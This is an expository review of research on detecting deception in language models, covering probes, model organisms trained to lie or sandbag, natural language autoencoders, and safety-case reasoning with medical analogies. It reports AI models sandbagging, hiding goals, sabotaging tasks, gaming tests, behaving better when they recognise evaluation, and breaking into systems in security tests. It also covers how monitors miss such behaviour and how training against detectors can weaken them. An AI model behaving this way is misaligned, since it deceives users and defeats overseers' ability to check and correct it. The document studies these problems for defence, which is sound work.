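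In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for deception directions in six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes on the activation at the last token. The best probes were more than 90% accurate, but accuracy was close to chance for the smallest models.

The directions were counted by training a probe, projecting its direction out of the activations, training another probe on what was left, and repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. The count was about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two of the larger models.

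The number of directions depends on the method used to find them, so a count of a hundred does not mean that the larger models have a hundred kinds of deception. Suppose activations have two numbers, the averages for deceptive and honest arguments differ by (1, 1), and the second number is much noisier than the first. A probe will rely mostly on the first number, so its direction will be close to (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves a difference of about (0, 1), which a second probe can still learn from, so this method counts two directions. Removing the difference of means, (1, 1), would instead make the two averages identical. Logistic regression would then find nothing more, and the count would be one.

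The result still shows that information about deception can survive removal of the direction a monitor reads. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that they studied true deception, because the models were following instructions to argue for wrong answers.

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether one probe could detect different kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7% and the choice of factual statements 2.5%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

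| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

On one dataset, in which models were pressured to contradict facts they knew, Apollo's instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374. This is worse than chance, so honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

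The scores in the bottom row of the table are optimistic because the researchers chose each specialised probe after seeing how it did on that dataset. When they trained probes on part of a dataset and tested them on the rest, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain something that separates honest from deceptive responses within each dataset, but a direction found in one setting often works badly in another. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them most and choose a probe to match, but the company can do this only for kinds of deception it has thought of.

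### Probes for sabotage and political falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, tried to solve this problem with more data and larger probes. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly every transcript, the conversation or common knowledge shows whether the last statement is false. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and the assistant says yes.

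Their most complex probe, called axial, is a small neural network that takes input from six layers and every token in the final exchange. Like Google's probe for cyberattacks, it is a population-level method but not a single direction.

The main test used AI agents working on ordinary tasks with software tools. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to do a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They then supplied the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and compared the probe's scores for the two.

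On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best language model monitoring the agent's actions reached 0.977. On the BashArena tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of one large agent's sabotage steps than the monitoring model did. Probes also cost far less to run. Their performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

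The comparison favours the probes in one respect. The agents had read instructions to carry out the side task, and their activations could contain traces of those instructions, which the monitoring models never saw. But a probe that detected only the instructions would have wrongly flagged the steps an agent took before it began the side task, which the researchers counted as harmless. It is unclear whether an agent that formed its own plan would have similar activations.

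BashArena also shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. Agents without a side task read or edited the firewall's list of trusted addresses in more than two-thirds of runs because their ordinary work required it. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to reduce false alarms.

They also tested models from China on politically sensitive questions, which the models sometimes answer with official falsehoods. Every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, the researchers discarded 81% to 92% of the answers, keeping only those that a judging model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. The probes would presumably do worse on borderline answers.

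Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded, may be easier to label, because a model that edits a test to make its broken code pass leaves evidence in the files. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one from the interpretability company Goodfire, as signs that probes can detect reward hacking in coding environments. Smith and colleagues also favour studying such behaviour, although they think most of it is reflexive. A probe that detects reward hacking would be useful to a developer but would be weak evidence about strategic deception.

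### Lies that models learn in training

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When they prompted the models to lie about facts the models knew, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. They then tested models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning.

This second test required evidence of what the models believed. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green. The model might be lying because it still represents the sky as blue, or it might now represent the sky as green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. If a probe detects no lie, nobody can tell whether the probe failed or the model wasn't lying. If the probe flags a lie, it might be detecting something else, such as unusual text. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms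 and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms. One assumes that every user is a woman. It uses the French feminine form "contente" when asked to translate a sentence about a pleasant trip to a bakery. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its private reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, and then denies it. Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. On unfamiliar tasks, the gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. Models trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

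The table compares three detectors on prompted and trained lies. Did-You-Lie is a new probe that reads the activation at the model's answer to a question about whether it lied. The unrelated-questions detector uses the model's answers to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

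| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still scored the lie higher than the honest answer in about three out of four pairs, but its threshold was wrong for these models. A detector that clears 99% of honest answers but catches only 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

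The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to produce the gender models' behaviour, Apollo's probe was still at chance, so it did not work on this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

A language model that read the private reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. The problem affects every detector to some extent, because tests can include only lies that researchers already have some way to detect.

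Other ways of establishing what a model believes also have problems. Hopkins and colleagues asked models a question neutrally and then again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. About 25% of their labels changed when another model with more information reviewed them. Some apparent lies were probably random changes of answer. Pressure or role-play may also sometimes change what a model represents as true, as may have happened with the scholar from 1500.

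### Whether the results conflict

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of the Security Institute's model organisms, so the results can be compared fairly directly. Their axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Simple probes trained on the same FIBS data but reading only one layer had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 in the deeper layers. Combining layers and tokens therefore accounted for between 0.09 and 0.21 of the improvement, and the rest came from differences such as the training data. This suggests that the negative result was partly due to the use of simple probes.

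The improvement looks smaller at a strict threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, removed its private reasoning, and measured how many lies the axial probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate. They added an eighth model organism of their own, which steers paying business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs.

| What the model hides | AUROC | Lies caught |
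| --- | --- | --- |
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |
| Steering users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Assuming that users are female | 0.81 | 48% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Assuming that users are male | 0.83 | 25% |
| Promoting itself over other models | 0.90 | 17% |
| Doing badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% |

The probe caught a median of 40% of lies at this threshold, so it missed more than half the lies for a typical model. It did no better overall than a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer "yes" and "no" to the question about truthfulness. That method had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe's, and caught a median of 39% of lies.

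The AUROC on maths rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the model deliberately getting a maths question wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that without the example, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. That is plausible, but the example also puts evidence of the lie into the conversation, which makes the lie more like the falsehoods in the training set.

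The Bird Labs model shows how an audit could miss a hidden goal even with an excellent probe. Its system prompt says whether the user has an enterprise or a free account, and the model has the hidden goal only with enterprise users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise users, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The low figure is probably correct, because the model behaves with free users as if it has no such goal. But an auditor who tested only free accounts would find nothing, and enterprise customers would still get biased advice.

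Auditors also need to know when to trust a probe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify those models. For one such model, Cedar, probe scores were clearly raised on many tests. For another, Oak, the probes indicated no more deception when the model was underperforming than when it had received the password that restored its abilities. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, even for Cedar.

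The positive and negative results are therefore mostly compatible. Probes work well on prompted lies and sabotage, and the newest ones also rank many trained lies correctly. Performance falls when the lies differ from the training examples or the detector uses a strict threshold. Hopkins and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned language models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but only to 0.70–0.75 on new kinds.

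Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they detect something only correlated with lying. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that detectors will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. The FIBS results strengthen the case for the weak hope, but recall of 40% is not enough for the strong one.

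### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method from Anthropic that describes an activation in ordinary English, without labelled examples or a decision in advance about what to look for. One language model writes a description of the activation, and a second, which gets only that description, tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the first learns to include information that helps the second.

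Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an online commentary on the method, reports such cases on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. These cases weaken the evidence from every other test in the audit.

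*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the researchers checked this finding in three other ways: they compared transcripts from tests with transcripts from real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested, and edited prompts to make them more realistic. Each time, the measure moved in the expected direction. This is good evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. It is weaker evidence that the state is a belief about being tested, since a state that responded to artificial-looking prompts would probably behave the same way.

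The descriptions can also contain false claims. Suppose a description says that the user is a nurse, lives in Ohio and wants to know a safe dose. If the second model ignored the part about Ohio, that part could be wrong without lowering the reconstruction score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the general criticism that users of the method treat reconstruction as its main test of quality, even though the score applies to the whole description and not to each claim. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims. They also found that results on every auditing test they used improved early in training, but that long training could make some results worse.

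Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a related tool called an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They asked it whether each model organism had responded truthfully. It detected 92% and 88% of the lies by the two gender models, far more than the probe did, but only 13% of the lies by the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. Its median recall of 43% was close to the probe's, and it takes much more compute to run.

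### What circuits have added

Neither these detectors nor the checks on Claude's awareness of tests relied on a circuit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders have taught its researchers a great deal, but that these tools "don't speak for themselves". Automated auditors that used natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines on a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models. There is no comparable result here for circuits, and Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which tools for looking inside a model did not help an automated auditor.

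The closest example is the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers traced a drop in accuracy to features for harm and refusal. They started from a failure they could already see, which an auditor looking for deception usually can't do.

Tracing circuits could help answer questions that the probe studies leave open. If researchers could trace how the maths model arrives at a wrong answer, they might learn whether it represents the goal in a form the probe can't read or has only learned a reflex. Hopkins and colleagues face a similar question about models that pick an answer because of a hint and then give a different reason. The model might be concealing the hint, or the part that writes the explanation might have no access to it. They did not test mechanistically which explanation is right. So far, the case for using circuits in audits rests on open questions like these rather than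 on deception found by tracing circuits.

### False alarms when deception is rare

Suppose the company's detector catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, the detector raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real because deceptive responses are so rare. An alarm is still useful, since it raises the odds of deception by a factor of 95, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 105.

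The table shows how the result changes with the detector. The second row uses the median recall from the hidden-goal tests.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 40% | 2% | 40 | 19,998 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

For about half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must be as low as the rate of deception. The company claims an even lower rate of deception, at most one misleading conversation in 100,000. At that rate, the detector in the first row would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real one, even if each conversation contained only one response.

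A second check on the flagged responses would help. If it had the same error rates as the first detector, and its errors were unrelated to the first's, it would keep about 90 of the 95 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. But if a customer asks for help writing a story and the first detector mistakes the fiction for lying, a second detector might easily do the same.

Retraining the assistant on flagged responses carries a different risk. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows that training against a detector can weaken it.

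The same detector can be much more useful for auditing whether a model has a hidden goal than for judging whether a particular response is a lie. Suppose auditors collect 200 denials of a goal they suspect and 200 denials of goals they know the model doesn't have. If the model has the suspected goal, a detector that catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers will flag about 80 of the first group and 4 of the second, a difference far too large to be chance. With the maths model's recall of 5%, it would flag about 10 and 4, which could easily be chance. The auditors also have to suspect the right goal and ask about it in a context where the model has it. The Bird Labs model, for example, has its goal only with enterprise users.

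## What a safety argument can claim from each kind of evidence

The company's engineers now have test results, an honesty score, some steering experiments and perhaps part of a circuit. Before they release the assistant, they have to argue from this evidence that it will knowingly mislead customers in fewer than one conversation in 100,000.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two and states what else has to be true. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company's safety case might have three steps:

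1. The assistant misled nobody in a large number of test conversations.
2. Customers' conversations will resemble the tests, and the assistant will behave the same way in both.
3. If the assistant does start to mislead someone, the monitor will block the answer before the customer sees it.

The first step reports evidence. The other two are assumptions, and each needs evidence of its own.

People may skip that work when a system has a good record. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years.

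In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of safety argument for advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that it would not cause one even if it could. The company cannot argue that its system is unable to mislead a customer about a refund, because doing so takes very little ability.

### What testing alone supports

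If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Engineers who see no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, since a higher rate would have given them less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
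| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

An automated system could run 300,000 test conversations, but a person or program also has to judge them. If the judge detects only 40% of misleading answers, the company needs 750,000 conversations with no detected failures to support the same claim.

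The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the engineers write 3,000 scenarios and have a model reword each one 100 times. If the assistant's honesty depends on the scenario and not the wording, they have only 3,000 independent tests, which can only rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in 1993 that someone who starts with no idea of a safety-critical program's failure rate and sees it pass n tests should expect only about an even chance that it will pass all of the next n. Any much stronger claim needs other evidence, which could include knowledge of how the system works.

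The calculation also assumes that the tests are representative of real use. New products and customers can weaken this assumption for any system, and the usual remedy is to collect newer test cases. Deception is a worse problem because the model may behave differently when tested. If it never misleads anyone in conversations it recognises as tests, then even three million such tests with no failures would provide no evidence of how it behaves with customers.

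Anthropic encountered a mild version of this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour measured in its tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025, describes this as a case in which interpretability researchers repaired a broken test. The direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

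This is probably the most useful thing steering can do for a safety case. It makes the tests more like real use, which supports the second step of the company's argument, and it does not require identifying a circuit. As Google DeepMind acknowledges, it is hard to show that the extra misbehaviour was there all along and is not a side effect of steering. The engineers could add random directions of the same length and check whether misbehaviour rises by as much. Because the correction was only partial, the rate in real use may not be 8%.

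Even when the counting is honest, a failure rate depends on which cases are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, a rate of one per 47,000, but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as severe, a rate of one per 120 million.

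Neither figure estimates how often Claude would break into a system if someone made the same mistake again. All four incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, so they are not independent, and Claude had no opportunity to break into a system in most of the 481 million transcripts. The wider search began with an automated filter, which passed on 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Either the filter or Claude could have missed an incident.

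### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 paper about medical AI that it is unreasonable to demand mechanistic explanations when medicine often does without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without knowing exactly why it works. London concluded that careful testing of accuracy and reliability matters more than whether anyone can explain a system's decisions.

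Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress them. In a trial published in 1991, two of these drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The trial is a warning against trusting a partial account of a mechanism, and equally against judging an intervention only by the score it improves. A developer would make the second mistake by steering a model and then checking only its honesty score.

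London's argument defends probes and steering well where the evidence resembles a drug trial. A trial measures the outcome that matters, in people like those who will take the drug. But a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug.

Drug trials are less helpful for predicting results in patients who differ from those in the trial. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a correlation in a sample can show that a drug works in that sample, but that a general claim also needs a plausible mechanism. Daniel Steel explained in a 2008 book how knowledge of mechanisms can justify applying a result from one population to another.

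One of Steel's examples was aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. More experiments on rats and mice could not show which animal was the better guide to humans, so researchers compared how the liver processes the poison in all three species. Where rats and mice process it differently, humans are more like rats, so the rat results are the better guide. Steel pointed out that researchers did not need to compare every step, because comparing a later stage is enough if any earlier difference must show up there.

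The company could use the same shortcut if everything that can make an answer misleading must act through the honesty score. A correlation on the company's tests cannot show that, so the engineers would need evidence about the connections.

Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, and that even well-understood mechanisms can behave paradoxically in new conditions. This is a fair objection to relying on mechanisms alone, and circuits in language models are understood much less completely than most medical mechanisms. But the objection leaves open what else could justify a claim about a population no one has tested yet.

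### A single number for consciousness

Anaesthetists have no agreed explanation of how their drugs remove consciousness, yet they use them safely on millions of people. In rare cases, known as awareness, a patient wakes during surgery but a muscle relaxant prevents them from moving or speaking. In studies that interviewed patients afterwards, about one or two in 1,000 remembered being awake.

The bispectral index (BIS) is meant to help prevent this. A monitor records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the forehead and combines several features of the signal into a number from 0 (no brain activity) to 100 (fully awake). The recommended range for surgery is 40 to 60. Like the honesty score, the index summarises the joint activity of a huge number of units without describing how they produce the state it is meant to track.

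In an early trial of 2,463 high-risk patients, two had awareness when anaesthetists used the index, compared with 11 under routine care. Two later trials compared the index with a simpler safeguard, an alarm that sounds when the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath is too low or too high.

| Trial | Awareness with the index | Awareness with the gas alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B-Unaware (2008) | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 |
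| BAG-RECALL (2011) | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 |

Awareness is so rare that only 13 cases occurred among thousands of patients. The difference in BAG-RECALL could be chance, so the trials do not show that the index is worse, but they do not support the claim that it is better. In B-Unaware the index rose above 60 in only one of the four cases, so an anaesthetist watching it closely would have had no warning in the other three.

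A 2015 study found one reason the index can fail. Ten volunteers took muscle relaxants without anaesthetic. They stayed fully conscious, but the index fell, often below 60 and in one case to 44, because it depends partly on electrical signals from facial muscles. Muscle activity and consciousness usually fall together during anaesthesia, so this dependence was easy to miss. Muscle relaxants reduce muscle activity without reducing consciousness, and they also prevent a conscious patient from alerting anyone.

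Anaesthetists could find this problem without a theory of consciousness, because they only had to know what the index responded to and test it in a condition where that differed from what they cared about. The company's engineers could do the same with their score, for example by looking for honest-sounding conversations in which the assistant misleads someone.

The anaesthesia research was not about AI, and the comparison is only an analogy. Unlike a patient, a model might evade monitoring, and its developer may retrain it every few months. Patients can also say afterwards whether they were awake, whereas a developer may never find out that a model's answer was deceptive. One patient waking does not make others more likely to wake, but every copy of a model has the same flaws, so one trigger could affect thousands of customers at once. Engineers also have some advantages over anaesthetists,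 because they can repeat a conversation exactly, change a single activation value, and run far more tests than a hospital could.

### Whether high reliability is out of reach

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in 2025 that neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent AI. He tentatively defined high reliability as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He had previously believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to achieve that reliability.

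Nanda argues that people hold the two kinds of evidence to different standards. They reject behavioural tests because a deceptive model can fake good behaviour, but overlook equally serious problems with looking inside the model. The tools for finding a network's features make errors. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but to rule it out, they would have to know that they had missed nothing. Nanda also thinks researchers can rarely be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

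One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another reader replied that no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it covered. Nanda added that an explanation might still include the deception, for instance in the exact values of features whose meaning researchers had slightly misunderstood. Thousands of rules that each make sense could also combine to do something nobody expected.

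Another reader thought Nanda's comparison might be unfair to internal methods. Companies put much more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into polishing a model organism. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work better in the laboratory than in real use, where activations could be more trustworthy evidence.

Nanda's conclusion about superintelligence is a forecast, and he is not very confident in it, partly because AI systems may themselves do an enormous amount of interpretability research. But the argument applies to the company even without superintelligence, because one in 100,000 is a demanding standard and the engineers have no method that could show that a rare mechanism is absent.

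Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has changed its own research accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team has moved away from complete reverse-engineering because progress was disappointing and most existing techniques struggle with large models, long reasoning and agents. The team now chooses a task that measures progress towards a safety goal and tries the simplest methods first. It had already given sparse-autoencoder research lower priority after classifiers built that way gave weak results. It argues that ambitious work should also prove its worth on such tasks, not that it should stop.

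One critic called it a trap to judge work on internals only by whether a measure improves. Such work takes more effort than simpler methods, so the critic argued that researchers who judge it this way will drop projects that teach them how models work but do not beat a simple baseline. The critic's example was natural language autoencoders, which can be useful to auditors even though nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

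The team's partial answer is that the task itself can require understanding. For example, researchers can try to uncover a hidden goal that someone else trained into a model, or use an explanation to predict the result of an intervention before they try it. The team also warns that a lie detector could score very well by catching only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" while missing strategic deception. This is good advice for research, but the critic's worry remains for assurance, because researchers can measure success on a task only where they already know the right answer, and the company needs to make a claim about cases where nobody does.

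### Layers of imperfect methods

Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods, with internal evidence as one part. If three detectors each miss 10% of deceptive answers and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of those answers (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of deceptive answers are of a kind that no detector catches. Each detector still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining answers. All three miss 5% + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01%. That is about 50 times the rate in the first calculation, although each detector's own miss rate is unchanged. A fourth detector of the same quality would make almost no difference.

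In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of the same program independently, then ran each version on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more than expected if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight versions failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

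AI safeguards can fail together in many ways. A model that recognises tests could pass both an ordinary evaluation and a test designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Two probes trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same unfamiliar lies.

A limit on what the assistant can do depends less on detecting deception. If the assistant can't report a refund as complete until the payment system confirms it, it can't lie about that, even if no detector recognises deception. The company would still need other safeguards against an assistant that conceals a fee.

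The engineers can estimate how often all their layers miss the same lie by running every layer on the same set of known lies and counting those that none of them catches. They should use that count instead of multiplying the separate miss rates. But the count covers only lies they know how to produce, so the layers can make the assistant safer by an amount the company can't reliably estimate.

People can also fail to notice that a layer is missing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's assessment, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, and this worsened its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

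### What developers currently claim

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments about the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave a rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. Its main disagreement with a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the evidence (METR, 2026). By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

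Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without Anthropic noticing. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because Anthropic treats not having seen severe hidden misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. That inference is only as strong as the evidence for the first claim, so that evidence must include more than the same monitoring finding nothing.

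The report also distinguishes misalignment that affects a wide range of inputs from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic calls severe, unknown misalignment of the widespread kind very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, partly because a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and current models are not capable enough. It acknowledges as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A rare mechanism would fall into this category, where the argument relies more on the model's limited capabilities than on evidence that the mechanism is absent.

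Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR came to a similar view of the whole argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

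An argument from limited capability gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If future models can do what current ones can't, developers will need better evidence about what those models would choose to do.

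Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can check such evidence yet, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A precise claim like the company's figure of one in 100,000 would at least be easier to dispute.

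Barez and colleagues say mechanistic methods are most needed to find intentions that a model's outputs hide, understand how the model produces a behaviour, verify that a capability is absent, and give guarantees beyond the tested inputs. They point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They see the methods as complementary. For example, a probe might flag deceptive reasoning, an intervention could help show whether the flag was a false positive, and researchers could use mechanistic analysis to investigate why the model was being deceptive.

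Current methods do not yet meet all of these needs. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a causal explanation may cover only one of several mechanisms, and that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one token, not behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. Even a correct explanation doesn't guarantee that developers can control the behaviour. Partial mechanistic evidence would be most useful to the company where its argument makes a specific assumption, for example that anything that makes an answer misleading also changes the honesty score.

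Any safety case also applies to only one version of a model. Barez and colleagues warn that updating a model after release can change its mechanisms without visibly changing its test performance. If the company retrains its assistant on last month's conversations, the engineers will have to check again that the honesty direction still represents what it did before, even if the new model passes all the old tests.
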